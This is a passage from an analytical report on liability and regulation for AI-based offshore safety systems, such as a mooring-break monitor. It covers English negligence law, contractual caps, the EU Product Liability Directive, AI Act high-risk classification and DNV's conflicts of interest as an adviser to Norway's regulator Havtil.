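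English courts have been more willing to protect people from injury than from financial loss. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the owners of a lost cargo sued a classification society whose surveyor had let a damaged ship sail with temporary repairs. The House of Lords held that the society owed them no duty of care. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had approved a home-built aircraft did owe a duty to a passenger injured in it. By analogy, an injured crew member would probably have a stronger claim against a careless adviser than an oil trader would for a late cargo.

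The operator's own claim against the vendor depends largely on their contract, which will usually limit the vendor's liability. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions must be reasonable. According to Naser, American courts typically refuse to enforce terms that completely free a professional from liability for gross negligence. But courts will often uphold a cap on financial losses agreed between two large companies.

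Such a cap can remove most of the vendor's financial interest in whether the monitor works. In the earlier example, an operator that relies on the monitor alone has an expected loss of $30,000 a year if the monitor misses 5 per cent of breaks and $300,000 if it misses half. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to $100,000 per accident, the vendor's expected payment is at most $10 a year in the first case and $100 in the second. The worse monitor costs the operator $270,000 more a year and the vendor only $90 more. Injury claims and damage to its reputation would add to the vendor's losses, but an operator that accepts a low cap should not expect the threat of a lawsuit to keep the vendor careful.

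### Suppliers' duties in Britain

Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies to anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work. So far as is reasonably practicable, they must make sure the article is safe and arrange the necessary testing. They must tell the buyer what use they designed or tested it for, and what conditions make it safe. If they later learn of a serious risk, they must update that information. These statutory duties are close to the ones derived above, and breaking the statutory duties is a criminal offence.

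The section may not cover a mooring monitor. The Act defines articles for use at work as plant and components of plant, and plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances. A monitor sold with its own sensors and computer fits that definition fairly well, but a program that the operator downloads may not.

If the buyer promises in writing to take specified steps to keep the article safe, the supplier's duty to make it safe is reduced as far as is reasonable. A vendor could therefore ask the operator to promise in writing to continue its annual inspections, but the vendor would still have a duty to provide information. Once the vendor in the example learned that the inspections had ended, it could hardly keep relying on the promise.

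### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive protects people, not companies. A crew member could claim for an injury, but the operator could not claim for its vessel, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. It can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it controlled the software updates that caused the defect or failed to provide an update needed for safety.

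An injured crew member would normally have to prove that the monitor was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This could be difficult with a neural network, so courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A court must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when judging whether it is defective. If the vendor knew that operators often cut inspections after buying a monitor, having labelled it "advisory" would be a weak defence.

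The directive does not apply in Britain. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not the EU, so new EU laws of this kind take effect there only after the EEA countries and Norway have adopted them. The same is true of the EU's AI Act.

### Whether the AI Act covers offshore petroleum

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, control the quality of its data and state its accuracy in the instructions. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a postponement in July moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

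The list of sensitive uses includes safety components in the supply of gas. Lootz and colleagues expected offshore AI to count as high-risk because energy production is critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, a briefing for energy companies, also gave a broad reading that included finding and producing oil and gas (upstream operations).

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are much narrower. They count natural gas production as part of gas supply, but a footnote excludes the oil subsector, including oil production. The company using the system must also be one that a member state has officially identified as a critical entity, and the system must directly protect the infrastructure. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects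 authorities to use them as a benchmark.

The next table applies the draft to some offshore systems. Every row except the first assumes a gas producer that a state has identified as critical.

| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mooring monitor on a vessel that produces only oil | No | The draft excludes oil production |
| Mooring monitor as the only warning | Yes | It detects a situation that may directly cause harm |
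| The same monitor beside working tension sensors | Unclear | Assessors should consider independent backups |
| Forecasts of compressor maintenance | No, if the safety systems work independently | The draft excludes a similar tool for gas pipelines |
| Patrol robot that only detects gas leaks | Unclear | The draft's examples of detection conflict |
| Learned system that closes a valve | Yes | It acts to prevent harm |

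Many offshore fields produce both oil and gas, and the draft's section on gas does not explain how to classify a system that serves both.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives conflicting examples. It classes a system that spots heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, because people could die if it missed one, but excludes a robot that patrols a heating plant, because the robot only detects problems and cannot intervene. A mooring monitor cannot intervene either, but missing a broken mooring is more like missing a heavy object on a weak bridge than missing a fault in a heating plant.

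A system's classification depends on the purpose the vendor intends, so the vendor has some influence over it. According to the European Commission, the vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to check the output. The Act also counts sales material as evidence of the intended purpose, so a brochure that promotes the monitor as a replacement for sensors could contradict a cautious manual. If an operator changes the purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, article 25 gives the operator the duties of a provider. This could happen to the operator that cut its inspections.

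McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the duties will not apply to most systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. An operator that installs a monitor next year may therefore avoid them for a long time. If retraining counts as a significant change, a monitor that the vendor retrains every three months would soon lose this exemption.

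If the draft becomes final as written, Havtil's expectation would be too broad, because much of the AI on oil-producing installations would fall outside the list of sensitive uses. Norway's petroleum rules would still apply to that AI.

### DNV's several roles

DNV sells assurance to offshore companies, writes recommended practices for them and announced the Smart Mooring monitor. According to DNV's *Understanding the safety impact of AI in offshore industries*, the regulator, Havtil, also hired DNV to study the safety of AI in the petroleum industry and judge whether Norway's regulations were good enough. DNV concluded that they were, if companies applied them correctly, and that the industry needed common guidelines.

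Both conclusions suit DNV, which earns money by helping companies follow guidance such as its own recommended practice for technology qualification. Lootz and colleagues point out that the existing rule on new technology refers to that practice. DNV's interest doesn't make the conclusions wrong. Havtil's staff also think the present rules are suitable for AI, but they rely on DNV's study in several places, so their agreement is only partly independent.

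Lootz and colleagues cite the study's warning that a system trained on too little data about rare incidents may be unable to detect them. A company interested only in sales might have left that warning out. DNV also has the kind of knowledge Havtil needed, and says that more than 15 of its experts took part. Few organisations with no commercial interest in the answer could have assembled such a group.

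Some safeguards are visible. Havtil published the study and named DNV as its author, so readers can take DNV's interests into account. The title page of Markussen and colleagues names one DNV employee who verified the work and another who approved it. These checks are useful for catching mistakes, but both people work for the company with the conflict, and Lootz and colleagues list the verifier as an author. DNV belongs to a foundation whose stated purpose is to protect life, property and the environment, which reduces the pressure from outside shareholders, but DNV still has to win contracts.

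DNV's account of the project doesn't mention any check for conflicts of interest, or any separation between the people who advised Havtil and those who sell AI services. It quotes the Havtil adviser who was the contact person for the study as calling DNV "the ideal partner" for the work. Customer testimonials are common, but praise from a regulator is especially valuable to a company that sells assurance to the businesses that regulator oversees.

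For its next study of this kind, Havtil could ask the adviser to publish a list of the learned systems and related services it sells. Havtil could also pay a university group that sells none of these to review the conclusions, especially any that recommend more guidelines of the kind the adviser writes. An operator can likewise hire someone other than the vendor to assess a mooring monitor, and pay the same fee if the assessor advises against it.
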